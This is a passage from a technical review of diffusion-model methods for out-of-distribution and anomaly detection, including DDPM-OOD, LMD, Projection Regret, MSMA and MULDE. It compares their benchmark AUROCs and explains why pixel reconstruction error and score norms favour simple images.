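| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | 0.973 | 0.923 | 0.990 |
| SVHN against CelebA | 0.997 | 0.875 | 0.996 |
| CelebA against CIFAR-10 | 0.863 | 0.983 | 0.990 |
| CelebA against SVHN | 0.775 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| FashionMNIST against MNIST | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.974 |

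With MSE alone, the score for CIFAR-10 against SVHN falls to 0.402. Measured pixel by pixel, the model restores house numbers more accurately than the kind of photograph it was trained on. This is the same failure seen with likelihoods, and adding LPIPS corrects it.

The failure is milder than with likelihoods, which scored 0.091 and 0.064 on this pair, and it affects fewer pairs. MSE alone scores 0.775 for CelebA against SVHN and 0.924 for FashionMNIST against MNIST, two pairs that the likelihood inverts. The choice of noise levels may explain part of the difference. The likelihood bound gives most weight to errors at low noise levels, whereas DDPM-OOD weights all 100 starting levels equally.

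Pixel errors tend to be small in plain images like those in SVHN, because most of the pixels are easy to predict. LPIPS may help with SVHN because it scales the features at each position to the same length before comparing them, so a small mistake in a flat area can count as much as a large one in a busy area. It also penalizes a patch of fur restored with slightly different hairs less than pixel error does. Graham and colleagues did not test this explanation.

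LPIPS is sometimes a worse measure than MSE. It does no better than guessing for CIFAR-10 against CelebA, where MSE scores 0.703, and it is also worse when SVHN is the familiar dataset. The average works because the measurement furthest from its usual value affects it most. It also beat two more complex ways of combining the 200 measurements, a one-class support vector machine and a Gaussian mixture model. For CIFAR-10 against CelebA, those scored 0.568 and 0.558, compared with 0.685 for the average. Graham and colleagues think both overfitted to noisy measurements.

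### Whether the method is unsupervised

Graham and colleagues call a detector unsupervised if its training requires only familiar data. The diffusion model and the calibration of the Z-scores meet that definition. AlexNet does not, because it learned its features by classifying labelled ImageNet photographs. The standard version of LPIPS also has weights fitted to human judgements of which of two distorted images looks closer to an original. Without this outside information, the detector fails on CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

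The labels may not be essential. Zhang, Isola and colleagues measured how often different distances agreed with people about which of two images was closer to a reference. Pixel distance scored 63.2%, three classification networks scored between 67.0% and 68.9%, and people scored 73.9%. Networks trained without human labels did about as well as the classifiers, while networks with random weights were little better than the traditional measures. Features learned without labels might therefore repair the detector too, but they would still have to be learned from a large collection of outside images.

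DDPM-OOD needs no labels for the familiar data and no examples of the unfamiliar data, but it needs a general-purpose image network. That is a much weaker requirement than having examples of the unfamiliar data, and many users could meet it. However, using such a network affects comparisons with detectors that use only the familiar images, because some of DDPM-OOD's advantage may come from the network's training on ImageNet.

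Graham and colleagues did not include a detector that used AlexNet's features without a diffusion model, which would show how much those features contribute. The diffusion model must contribute something, since LPIPS compares each input with its own reconstruction and would be zero for a perfect copy. AlexNet was trained on photographs, so little of its training applied directly to the MedNIST scans, though its general sensitivity to edges and textures may still have helped.

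### Why pixel error favours simple images

Javid and colleagues proved that the split they used for CIFAR-10 and SVHN holds for any two distributions. Let p be the familiar distribution and q the unfamiliar one, and let p_σ and q_σ be their densities after adding noise of variance σ². Suppose that the detector uses the ideal denoiser for p. The average squared error on q minus the average squared error on p is then

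gap = (V_q − V_p) + σ⁴ · E‖∇log p_σ − ∇log q_σ‖²

where V_q is the lowest average error that any denoiser could reach on q, V_p is the same for p, and the expectation is over noised samples from q. As before, the first term compares how easy the two kinds of data are to denoise, and the second is the penalty for using the wrong denoiser, here written as a difference between scores.

The earlier example of two Gaussians shows this in numbers. In each dimension, the familiar data have variance 1, the unfamiliar data 0.25 and the added noise 1. Half the variance of a noised familiar value is noise, so the ideal familiar denoiser halves its input. The error it leaves on a value x with noise ε is x − (x + ε)/2 = (x − ε)/2, which gives these average squares:

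- familiar data: (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5
- unfamiliar data: (0.25 + 1)/4 = 0.3125

The familiar denoiser thus makes smaller errors on data it was not built for. The ideal denoiser for the unfamiliar data would multiply its input by 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 and reach an average error of 0.2. The first term of the gap is therefore 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. The two denoisers multiply their input by 0.5 and 0.2, so their outputs differ by 0.3 times the noised value, which has an average square of 1.25. The penalty is 0.3² × 1.25 = 0.1125, and the gap is

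−0.3 + 0.1125 = −0.1875 = 0.3125 − 0.5

In 3,072 dimensions, the total squared error averages 1,536 for familiar data and 960 for unfamiliar data. The familiar totals have a standard deviation of only 39, so the AUROC is practically 0, as it was for the likelihood.

Using more noise levels doesn't help in this example. For noise of variance σ², the gap is −0.75 · (σ²/(1 + σ²))², which is negative at every level. Z-scores don't help either, because they subtract the same usual value from every input, which leaves the order unchanged.

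DDPM-OOD denoises in many steps instead of one, so the formula doesn't describe its errors exactly. But unfamiliar data in the example still have a lower average error than familiar data if the sampler follows the probability-flow ODE back from the noise, as PLMS approximately does. The ODE multiplies the noised value by 1/√2, which gives average errors of 0.586 for familiar data and 0.521 for unfamiliar data.

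In this example, the penalty cancels 37.5% of the unfamiliar data's advantage, which is within the range Javid and colleagues measured for SVHN. The sum of their two estimated terms was within 8.3% of the observed gap.

The formula also implies that pixel error should not be inverted for flipped images. An ideal denoiser for upside-down faces is the one for ordinary faces with a flip before and after it, so both kinds of face are equally easy to denoise. The first term is therefore zero, and only the penalty remains. In Graham and colleagues' results, the eight AUROCs for flipped images range from 0.502 to 0.865 with MSE alone, as predicted. Pixel error does contain information about what the model has learned, but a large difference in difficulty can hide it.

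The formula applies only to squared error, so it gives no guarantee about LPIPS in either direction.

### Satellite images

Pixel error causes the same problem outside the standard benchmarks. In *Detecting Out-Of-Distribution Earth Observation Images with Diffusion Models*, Le Bellier and Audebert (2024) trained diffusion models on satellite images of Germany and Louisiana taken before floods. They tested whether the models could detect images taken after a flood, images with visible flooding, and images of the other region.

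One of their detectors adds noise at a single level, denoises the image in one step and averages the error over several draws of noise. Another, ODEED, follows the probability-flow ODE from the image to an intermediate noise level and back, without adding random noise.

| Unfamiliar images | Model trained on | One step, MSE | One step, LPIPS | ODEED, MSE | ODEED, LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
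| After the flood | Germany | 0.288 | 0.745 | 0.656 | 0.879 |
| After the flood | Louisiana | 0.422 | 0.909 | 0.690 | 0.945 |
| Visible flooding | Germany | 0.685 | 0.605 | 0.836 | 0.753 |
| Visible flooding | Louisiana | 0.734 | 0.768 | 0.869 | 0.641 |
| Other region | Germany | 0.863 | 0.796 | 0.412 | 0.543 |
| Other region | Louisiana | 0.335 | 0.821 | 0.609 | 0.683 |

One-step MSE tends to be lower for images taken after a flood than for familiar images, so it ranks them the wrong way round. LPIPS corrects this, as it does on SVHN. When the unfamiliar images come from the other region, MSE detects images of Louisiana when the model was trained on Germany but fails in the reverse case, as one would expect if images of Louisiana were harder to denoise.

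ODEED has no bottleneck, so it works for a different reason from DDPM-OOD. An exact solution of the ODE can be run backwards from any point and would therefore return every image unchanged, in-distribution or not. ODEED's errors come from solving the ODE in a limited number of steps (20, or 5 at low noise levels). They probably depend on how sharply the path bends, since sharper bends make larger numerical errors more likely.

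Le Bellier and Audebert chose the noise level on a validation set, a tuning step that DDPM-OOD avoids, and the best level depended on both the task and the measure of difference. Their results also leave some doubt about what the detectors respond to. Using ODEED and LPIPS, a model trained on Germany separated Louisiana's images from before and after the flood with an AUROC of 0.946, compared with 0.945 for the model trained on Louisiana. Since training on the right region made almost no difference here, the score may reflect a general change in the images more than unfamiliarity. In a simpler test, detecting clouds, one-step MSE scored 0.851, slightly less than the 0.883 from average brightness alone.

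### Head scans and other uses

Graham, Pinaya and colleagues (2023) later extended their DDPM-OOD method to three-dimensional scans in *Unsupervised 3D out-of-distribution detection with latent diffusion models*. A diffusion model of the full volume would need too much memory, so they first compressed each scan with a separate autoencoder. The diffusion model then reconstructed the compressed scan from 50 noise levels, and they compared the decompressed reconstructions with the original scan using MSE and LPIPS. They trained the models on CT scans of the head and tested them on scans of other types and on deliberately damaged head scans.

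With the two stronger compression settings, the detector reached an AUROC of 1.000 against every other type of scan. It scored between 0.946 and 1.000 on head scans with missing slices, but only 0.586 and 0.612 on scans mirrored left to right. With the weakest compression, its AUROC was only 0.035 on MRI scans of the hippocampus and 0.003 on head scans dimmed to 1% of their normal brightness. It ranked almost all of these nearly black volumes as more in-distribution than normal head scans, even though its score included LPIPS.

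Graham and colleagues attribute this to the size of the compressed scans. Weaker compression leaves more values to average over, so the same noise hides less. The noise schedule was therefore too weak a bottleneck, and the model could restore the dark volumes accurately from many of the 50 levels. Using many levels removes the need to pick one, but their range still has to suit the size of the input.

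Other groups have used diffusion reconstruction on different kinds of images. *Histogram- and Diffusion-Based Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) adapts DDPM-OOD to brain and abdominal scans, with a separate model for each. *Learning Moisture-Induced Damage From Vision* describes a 3D-printing monitor that uses a diffusion model trained only on normal prints. The system first crops each camera image around the nozzle and removes the background, so that the error reflects only the newly printed surface. *Quantitative benchmarking of anomaly detection methods in digital pathology images* notes that pixel-based scores for tissue images often react too strongly to edges and background regions, which is why many detectors in that field add a perceptual measure.

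## Reconstruction by masking and by repeated projection

DDPM-OOD adds noise to every pixel of an image, reconstructs the image, and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign that it is out of distribution. LMD also uses reconstruction error, but it masks parts of the image completely and leaves the rest intact. Projection Regret adds noise as DDPM-OOD does, but corrects the error separately for each image.

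### Lifting an image off the manifold

*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) introduces LMD, short for Lift, Map, Detect. The method assumes that images of one kind lie on a manifold, a thin curved surface in the space of all pixel values. Masking the middle of a face lifts the image off this surface, because a face with a hole in it no longer looks like a face. A diffusion model trained on faces then fills the hole with something face-like, which maps the image back to the surface near where it started. The model would also fill a hole in a picture of a fire hydrant with face-like parts, so the result would be further from the original. LMD detects out-of-distribution images by measuring this distance.

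A diffusion model can fill in missing regions (inpainting) without retraining. Let the mask M be 1 where a pixel stays visible and 0 where it is hidden. The procedure starts from pure noise and repeats three steps until no noise remains:

1. Denoise the current image by one step, from level t to level t − 1.
2. Add noise to the original image, up to the same level t − 1.
3. Combine the two, taking visible pixels from the noised original and hidden pixels from the denoised image:

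x_{t−1} = M · x_{t−1}^original + (1 − M) · x_{t−1}^denoised

The visible pixels therefore guide the hidden ones at every noise level.

LMD hides half of the image with an 8 × 8 checkerboard mask, whose squares are each four pixels wide in a 32 × 32 image. The detector fills in each image ten times, swapping the hidden and visible squares each time, and computes the LPIPS distance between each result and the original. Its score is the median of the ten distances, which limits the effect of outliers.

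LMD's ten reconstruction attempts, at 1,000 denoising steps each, take 10,000 runs of the network, about twice as many as DDPM-OOD. The attempts can run in parallel, but the steps within each must run in sequence. Liu and colleagues consider LMD too slow for real-time use at present, though faster samplers might help.

### Results with one fixed mask

Liu and colleagues used the same settings for twelve pairs of datasets. The table shows nine of these pairs, with three of the seven baselines. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters in the same format as MNIST. The "pretrained features" baseline uses SimCLRv2, a network pretrained on ImageNet, to measure how far an image's features lie from those of the familiar images. It does not use a diffusion model.

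| Familiar against unfamiliar | Likelihood | Minus PNG size | Pretrained features | LMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.180 | 0.870 | 0.888 | 0.992 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 0.520 | 0.568 | 0.806 | 0.607 |
| CIFAR-100 against SVHN | 0.193 | 0.792 | 0.776 | 0.985 |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 0.495 | 0.468 | 0.543 | 0.568 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | 0.974 | 0.973 | 0.999 | 0.914 |
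| SVHN against CIFAR-100 | 0.970 | 0.976 | 0.999 | 0.876 |
| MNIST against KMNIST | 0.948 | 0.903 | 0.887 | 0.984 |
| KMNIST against MNIST | 0.152 | 0.951 | 0.582 | 0.978 |
| FashionMNIST against MNIST | 0.172 | 0.912 | 0.647 | 0.992 |

LMD had the highest average over the twelve pairs, 0.907, compared with 0.833 for the complexity correction and 0.821 for pretrained features. The likelihoods, which also come from a diffusion model, are inverted on SVHN, as in the earlier measurements. Subtracting the PNG size worked in both directions between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, unlike in the experiments of Heng and colleagues, so the details of the calculation evidently matter.

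In this table, LMD barely separates CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, and it does worse than the plain likelihood when SVHN is the familiar dataset. To explain the SVHN result, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Projection Regret*, looked at the SVHN images with the highest LMD scores. The checkerboard mask sometimes hid the parts that identify the digit, so the model filled in something different and the familiar image got a large error.

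Liu and colleagues also tested larger photographs, using 100 familiar images of celebrity faces and 100 unfamiliar images from ImageNet. A single attempt per image gave an AUROC of 0.991. They used a network trained on a different collection of faces, because the available celebrity model had been trained on every image in its dataset and might have memorised them.

### Masking compared with noising

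Liu and colleagues measured what masking contributes by replacing it with noise and keeping everything else the same. They noised each image to level 500 of 1,000, denoised it, and took the median LPIPS distance over ten attempts.

| Damage | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | FashionMNIST against MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.600 | 0.976 | 0.941 |
| Mask | 0.607 | 0.992 | 0.992 |

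Masking makes almost no difference on CIFAR-100. On the other two dataset pairs, it cuts the share of wrongly ranked image pairs from 2.4% to 0.8% and from 5.9% to 0.8%. But most of LMD's success on SVHN comes from something that the versions with and without masking share.

Masking also brings back a form of the bottleneck problem, because the right mask depends on how well one part of a familiar image predicts another. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, six different masks all scored between 0.978 and 0.992. For MNIST against KMNIST, a 16 × 16 checkerboard scored 0.997, while a single square over the centre scored below 0.5. The central square hides most of a digit, so the model can reconstruct even a familiar digit as a different one. On faces, larger holes worked slightly better than the 8 × 8 checkerboard, since the visible part of a face predicts much of the rest.

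### Background bias

Choi and colleagues attribute the poor results on CIFAR-100 to background bias. Photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have similar skies, lawns and walls, and differ mainly in the object. A reconstruction error over the whole image mixes changes to the object with changes to the background, and the background often covers more of the image than the object does.

In one example, a model trained on churches reconstructs a photograph of a bridge. The model turns the bridge into a church, as it should, but the altered region is small, so the LPIPS distance is lower than for a real church whose surroundings changed more.

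*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) found a related bias in diffusion classifiers, which label an image with the text prompt that gives the lowest denoising error. This error was lower on the object than on the background at every noise level. In tests of dependence on the background, their accuracy fell by 15 to 19 percentage points, compared with about 2 for OpenCLIP, which matches images to text without reconstructing images. Diffusion classifiers use pixel-aggregated error instead of LPIPS, so the size of the effect may not carry over to LMD.

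### Projecting an image twice

Projection Regret estimates the background's share of the error and subtracts it. It uses a consistency model, a type of network that Yang Song and colleagues introduced in 2023. All the points on one path of the probability-flow ODE lead back to the same clean image, and a consistency model learns to jump there from any of them in a single run. If f is the network and z is Gaussian noise, the projection of an image x at noise strength t is

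Π_t(x) = f(x + t · z, t)

At a moderate strength of about 1.09 on a scale that runs to 80, a model trained on CIFAR-10 changed the objects in CIFAR-100 and SVHN images but left most of the background unchanged.

The detector projects x to get x′ = Π_α(x), and then compares how much a further projection changes each of them:

S(x) = E[d(x, Π_β(x))] − E[d(x′, Π_β(x′))]

Here d is the LPIPS distance, α and β are two noise strengths, and the averages are over the random noise. The first term includes changes to both object and background. The image x′ has a similar background but already shows a familiar object, so the second term should consist mostly of background changes.

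Suppose the two distances are 0.30 and 0.28 for a church among trees, and 0.22 and 0.12 for a bridge under a plain sky. The first distance alone would rank the church as more unfamiliar. Subtracting the second gives 0.02 for the church and 0.10 for the bridge, which correctly ranks the bridge as more unfamiliar. DDPM-OOD's Z-scores instead subtract the same usual error from every image.

With a perfect model, familiar images would score zero on average. Noising them and following the ODE back produces images with the same distribution as the originals, so both terms have the same average. This holds only if the process returns all the way to a clean image. A single step of an ordinary denoiser gives a blurred average instead, and Choi and colleagues found that such projections detected out-of-distribution images less well at higher noise strengths.

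The consistency model makes the double projection affordable. For CIFAR-10, the detector uses 40 first projections and 10 further ones from each, with matching projections of the original:

400 + 40 + 400 = 840 runs

It adds up the scores from eight pairs of noise strengths, which takes 6,720 runs in total. This is only slightly fewer than LMD needs, but nearly all of them can run in parallel because each projection depends on at most one earlier run. With 10 first projections and 5 further ones, the total falls to 880, while the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 falls only from 0.775 to 0.761. An ordinary diffusion model with many denoising steps scored 0.763 at the smaller setting, so using the faster network barely lowered the AUROC.

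Choi and colleagues chose the noise strengths without using any unfamiliar data. They found the pair that best separated familiar images from rotated copies, and used several pairs around it.

### Results on similar datasets

The table compares Projection Regret with LMD, both running on consistency models. LSUN contains photographs of rooms and buildings.

| Familiar against unfamiliar | LMD | Projection Regret |
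|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 0.620 | 0.775 |
| CIFAR-10 against LSUN | 0.734 | 0.837 |
| CIFAR-10 against ImageNet | 0.686 | 0.814 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.979 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 0.573 | 0.577 |
| CIFAR-100 against LSUN | 0.678 | 0.682 |
| CIFAR-100 against SVHN | 0.968 | 0.945 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | 0.832 | 0.995 |

Most of the improvement on CIFAR-100 comes from subtracting the second term. A single projection with LPIPS scored 0.667, the subtraction raised this to 0.760, and combining several pairs of noise strengths raised it to 0.775. Choi and colleagues chose the noise strengths for this breakdown based on their results on the same task, so the first two figures may be slightly too high.

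A test with coloured digits isolates the effect of the background more directly, because the unfamiliar images had the same background colours as the familiar ones and differed only in the digit. Projection Regret scored 0.990, against 0.867 for an earlier method that used class labels. However, digits on plain colours are far simpler than photographs, and the object is much more clearly separated from the background.

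The gains nearly vanish when CIFAR-100 is the familiar dataset. A model trained on ten classes has to turn most unfamiliar objects into one of those ten, which changes them visibly. A model trained on a hundred classes, including several kinds of vehicle and many animals, can probably reconstruct a CIFAR-10 truck or dog almost unchanged, in which case subtracting the background can't help. Bhuyan (2026), in *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models*, gives a similar explanation for both detectors, which is that reconstruction succeeds when the two datasets contain the same kinds of object.

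Choi and colleagues also trained on one CIFAR-10 class at a time and treated the other nine as unfamiliar. Projection Regret averaged 0.855, above LMD's 0.727 but below the 0.886 of a network trained to recognise how an image had been rotated and shifted. Multiplying Projection Regret's score by that network's gave 0.908, so the two evidently capture different information.

### What both detectors owe to LPIPS

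Both groups tried other measures of difference. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure without a trained network. The SimCLRv2 row uses the distance between the features of the original and the reconstruction. A dash marks a combination that neither group reported.

| Measure | LMD, SVHN | LMD, CIFAR-100 | Projection Regret, SVHN | Projection Regret, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
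| MSE | 0.155 | 0.548 | – | – |
| SSIM | 0.329 | 0.624 | 0.328 | 0.629 |
| LPIPS | 0.992 | 0.607 | 0.993 | 0.775 |
| SimCLRv2 features | 0.970 | 0.713 | – | – |
| Consistency model's own features | – | – | 0.917 | 0.734 |

CIFAR-10 is the in-distribution dataset throughout. With MSE or SSIM, both detectors tend to rank SVHN images as more in-distribution than CIFAR-10 images. This inversion is stronger for LMD with MSE than for DDPM-OOD, which scores 0.402, perhaps because the hidden squares of a plain image are easy to guess from their neighbours.

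The earlier example of two Gaussians shows why subtracting a second projection doesn't remove the need for a better measure. Take noise of variance 1 at both stages and squared error as the distance. A perfect model's projection divides the noised value by √2, and the score works out to

S(x) = 0.043 · (‖x‖² − 3,072)

The score averages 0 for familiar data, as it should, but −99 for the less spread-out unfamiliar data. It rises with ‖x‖², as the plain error does, so it ranks inputs in the same order and fails just as badly.

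The method in the last row of the table is the most promising way to avoid outside data. It adds a little noise to two images and compares the features that the consistency model itself computes for them. These features did slightly better than LPIPS on LSUN (0.865 against 0.837) and kept most of the performance on SVHN. However, they may not be completely independent of LPIPS. A consistency model's training loss also needs a measure of difference, and the original CIFAR-10 settings, which Choi and colleagues followed, used LPIPS.

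### When the familiar images are varied

This difficulty grows when the familiar dataset is as broad as ImageNet. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Perceptual Distance*, found that a model trained on ImageNet also fills in unfamiliar photographs convincingly, and LMD averaged only 0.545 in their tests. A model that has learned fur, leaves, sky and metal can repair small gaps in almost any photograph. Projection Regret might also struggle with large, varied images, since Choi and colleagues note that consistency models often generate worse pictures than diffusion models.

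Fang and colleagues also reconstruct the image, but they use the classifier that the detector is meant to protect to compare the reconstruction with the original. Their method, DDR, measures the distance between the two images' features and the ratio of the classifier's confidence in them. In one case, the diffusion model reconstructed a cockatiel as a hamster, and the change in confidence was large enough to identify the original as out-of-distribution, although the feature distance was not.

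DDR averaged 0.847 on four unfamiliar datasets with one classifier and 0.859 with another. The best detectors using the same classifiers without a diffusion model averaged 0.843 and 0.801, so the reconstruction added very little with the first classifier and more with the second. DDR took about 2.3 seconds per image on a graphics card. Unlike LMD and Projection Regret, it needs a classifier trained on labelled familiar images, so it is not unsupervised.

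## Score norms at several noise levels

A diffusion network's output is, up to scaling, an estimate of the score, so a detector can use it without computing a likelihood or restoring an image. *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mahmood, Oliva and Styner, 2020) introduced such a detector, Multiscale Score Matching Analysis (MSMA). It measures the length, or norm, of the score at ten noise levels and checks whether the ten lengths together look like those of a familiar image.

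### Why one score norm is not enough

The score equals the gradient of the density divided by the density itself:

‖∇ log p(x)‖ = ‖∇p(x)‖ / p(x)

The score is the gradient of the density divided by the density, so its norm tends to be large where the density is low. This suggests flagging inputs with large score norms. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) gives another argument for the same rule. If a point has high density but almost no probability mass around it, the density should change rapidly nearby, so the score norm should be large. The paper applied the rule to a classifier reinterpreted as a density model. In Mahmood and colleagues' comparison, the rule achieved 0.83 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, while the same model's log-likelihood achieved 0.67.

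But the score's norm is also small wherever the density is flat, including at the peaks where familiar data gather, at small isolated peaks, and in regions where the density is low throughout. In the earlier example of two Gaussians, the score of the familiar distribution is −x, so its norm is the distance from the centre. Unfamiliar points lie only half as far out as familiar ones, so a rule that flags large norms ranks practically every pair of familiar and unfamiliar points in the wrong order. The argument about mass fails here because the region near the unfamiliar points has little volume, not because the density changes quickly.

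Mahmood and colleagues found a similar problem in a network trained on FashionMNIST. At the lowest noise level, where the noised density is closest to the true one, CIFAR-10 photographs had large score norms, as they should, but MNIST digits had about the same score norms as clothing. The paper does not show this test for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, though a small norm is ambiguous there for the same reason.

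Denoising offers another way to see the problem. If noise of strength σ is added without shrinking the image, the ideal denoiser's output is

D(x, σ) = x + σ² · s(x, σ)

The norm of the score measures how much the denoiser changes the image. Plain images may need little change, so this measure can favour them, as reconstruction error does.

### How stronger noise helps

Adding noise to data smooths their density, and stronger noise lets a dense region affect the score from further away. Mahmood and colleagues illustrate this on a line, with familiar data around 10, one group of outliers in a sparse region around 30, and another at a small separate peak around 50. At noise strength 0.1, the outliers around 30 already have large score norms. Those around 50 still have small norms at strength 10, and their scores start to point clearly towards the familiar data only at strength 20. At that strength,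 however, outliers closer to the familiar data have ordinary score norms, so no single noise level detects every outlier.

### The ten-number profile

MSMA uses a noise-conditioned score network, a forerunner of today's diffusion models that Yang Song and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2019. The detector works as follows:

1. Train the network on familiar images at ten noise strengths, from σ = 1 down to 0.01, each about 0.6 times the one before. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the strongest noise hides most of the image and the faintest is practically invisible.
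2. Run the network on each training image once for every noise level, and record the length of the score multiplied by σ. The multiplication keeps the levels on a similar scale.
3. Fit a simple model to the resulting ten-number profiles.
4. Compute the profile of a new image in the same way, and flag the image if its profile is unusual.

The network receives the image without added noise, and only the stated noise level changes between runs. Judging an image takes ten runs, which can happen in parallel.

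Mahmood and colleagues tried three models for the third step. A Gaussian mixture describes the profiles as up to 20 overlapping clusters. A small normalizing flow learns their density, which is much easier with a profile's ten numbers than with an image's 3,072 values. A nearest-neighbour search measures how far a new profile lies from the five closest training profiles.

### Why the direction does not matter

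All three models flag scores that are unusually short or unusually long. In the two-Gaussian example, the lengths of familiar scores vary by only about 1%, so unfamiliar scores of half the usual length are easy to detect. Heng and colleagues point out that theory predicts that score norms will differ between distributions, but not which distribution's will be larger. Their own detector, which sums statistics along a deterministic path from image to noise, therefore fits a density to familiar values.

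*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) had already proposed a two-sided test on the likelihood. A profile of score norms across noise levels can detect differences that such a test misses. Suppose an image's 3,072 values are all Gaussian with mean zero. Half describe coarse structure and have variance 1, and the rest describe fine detail and have variance 0.01. Unfamiliar images have 1.5 times the usual coarse variance and half the usual fine variance. These changes cancel out in the average log-likelihood, so a one-sided likelihood test has an AUROC of about 0.5 and a two-sided test about 0.54.

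For a value x with variance v, the score at noise strength σ is −x/(v + σ²). Fine detail therefore dominates the norm at faint noise, and coarse structure dominates it at strong noise:

| Noise strength | Score length of unfamiliar images, relative to familiar ones |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.71 |
| 0.32 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.21 |

The score lengths of familiar images vary by about 2% or less, so the differences at noise levels 0.01 and 1 are very large by comparison. A detector that used only the middle noise level would miss them. One that flagged only images with long scores would work at strong noise but rank the images backwards at faint noise.

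A profile still discards the direction of the score. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* (2022) illustrates this with a five-dimensional standard Gaussian, where the point (√5, 0, 0, 0, 0) has a typical length although its coordinates are oddly distributed. Adding noise levels would not help here, because the score at every level is −x scaled down, so its norm depends only on the length of x.

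### Results on images

| Familiar against unfamiliar | Gaussian mixture | Flow | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.955 | 0.967 | 0.991 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | 0.976 | 0.970 | 0.976 |
| FashionMNIST against MNIST | 0.826 | 0.821 | 0.693 |

MSMA works in both directions between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with the same settings and no outside image network. It does worse on FashionMNIST against MNIST, though still far better than the raw likelihood, which scored 0.089. Nearest-neighbour search gives the best result for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, 0.991, but the worst for the greyscale pair, so the higher score is too optimistic a guide to new data. Mahmood and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the digits may have ordinary norms at each noise level in unusual combinations. A mixture or a flow can learn which combinations are normal, whereas a plain distance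 ignores how the norms at different levels vary together.

Heng and colleagues ran MSMA on their twelve dataset pairs. It averaged 0.945, compared with 0.689 for the diffusion likelihood, and needed 10 network runs instead of 1,000. Its weakest result was 0.615, for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Mahmood and colleagues had reported nearly perfect scores for CIFAR-10 against small versions of TinyImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes. Since those photographs have much the same kinds of subject as CIFAR-100, the detector was probably responding more to fine detail, such as traces of resizing or cropping, than to what the pictures showed.

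In tests by Mahmood and colleagues, the default of ten noise levels performed close to the best, while three were too few. Raising the strongest noise above σ = 1 did not improve the results. These tests used unfamiliar images, but the defaults came from Song and Ermon's image generator and were not tuned for detection.

MSMA was also trained on brain scans of children aged 9 to 11 and tested on scans of younger children. With the Gaussian mixture, the AUROC was 0.999 at age one, 0.997 at two, 0.961 at four and 0.950 at six. The decline with age suggests that the detector responds to brain development. However, the younger children's scans came from a different database, so scanning differences could account for part of the result. *Localizing Anomalies via Multiscale Score Matching Analysis* (2024) adapts the method to patches of a scan to show where an anomaly lies.

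### Categorical data

A score is a gradient, and categories such as "married" or "single" have no gradient. Mahmood, Oliva and Styner (2023), in *Anomaly Detection via Gumbel Noise Score Matching*, get around this by turning each category into a list of probabilities, one for each possible value, and then blurring the list. If α is the original list, with a small constant added to avoid zeros, the blurred version on a logarithmic scale is

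y_k = (log α_k + G_k)/λ − log Σ_i exp[(log α_i + G_i)/λ]

where the G values are random draws from a Gumbel distribution. The temperature λ plays the part of the noise level. As it rises, the probabilities become more equal and the original category becomes harder to identify. A network learns the score at 20 temperatures between 2 and 20, and a Gaussian mixture judges the resulting 20-number profile.

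The method had the highest average precision on four of seven tabular datasets, though its lead was clear on only three. Average precision is the typical share of flagged items that are anomalies, so random guessing scores about the share of anomalies in the test set. On a set of network intrusions with 4% anomalies, the method reached 0.824, against 0.712 for the next best. On census records it reached 0.478 against 0.412, but 40% of the test records were anomalies, so even the best result was only slightly better than guessing. ECOD, a simple statistical method, beat it on solar flare data, 0.722 to 0.633.

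The same approach can check image segmentation, the task of assigning every pixel to a class. Mahmood and colleagues trained a network on photographs paired with correct segmentations, then used it to rank 1,449 predictions from another model. Many of the 50 most anomalous predictions missed all or part of an object. Among those 50, predictions with higher anomaly scores also tended to have larger segmentation errors. The main drawback is training time. Training took a million steps and up to a day, whereas the simplest competing methods train in seconds.

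### Density profiles for video

*MULDE* (Micorek, Possegger and colleagues, 2024) replaces score norms with log-densities because the score is zero both at peaks in the density, where normal data gather, and at low points between peaks, where anomalies may lie. Comparing norms across several noise levels lessens this problem in simple cases. The score halfway between two identical clusters is zero at every noise level, but strong noise merges the clusters and gives the normal data larger score norms. A two-sided test could then flag the midpoint because its norm is too small. However, Micorek and colleagues find that some peaks and low points remain indistinguishable across a range of noise levels.

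The network f outputs a single number. Training matches the gradient of f to the usual denoising target, which makes f equal to the negative log-density of the noised data plus an unknown constant. This constant could differ between noise levels, so a penalty on f(x)² for clean training data helps align the constants. A Gaussian mixture then scores the values of f at 16 noise levels.

MULDE works on features that a pretrained network extracts from video, not on pixels. The table gives AUROCs for detecting abnormal frames, such as those showing fights or accidents, with one threshold for all videos. Micorek and colleagues adapted MSMA to the same features for comparison.

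| Dataset | MSMA | MULDE without the penalty | MULDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShanghaiTech | 0.767 | 0.784 | 0.813 |
| UCF-Crime | 0.645 | 0.759 | 0.785 |
| UBnormal | 0.703 | 0.713 | 0.728 |

Switching from gradients to densities made a large difference only on UCF-Crime, a collection of real surveillance footage. On ShanghaiTech, intermediate noise levels worked best when a single level was used, and the mixture did slightly better than the best single level. The profile's main benefit there was that it didn't require knowing which level to choose.

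### Whether one noise level is enough

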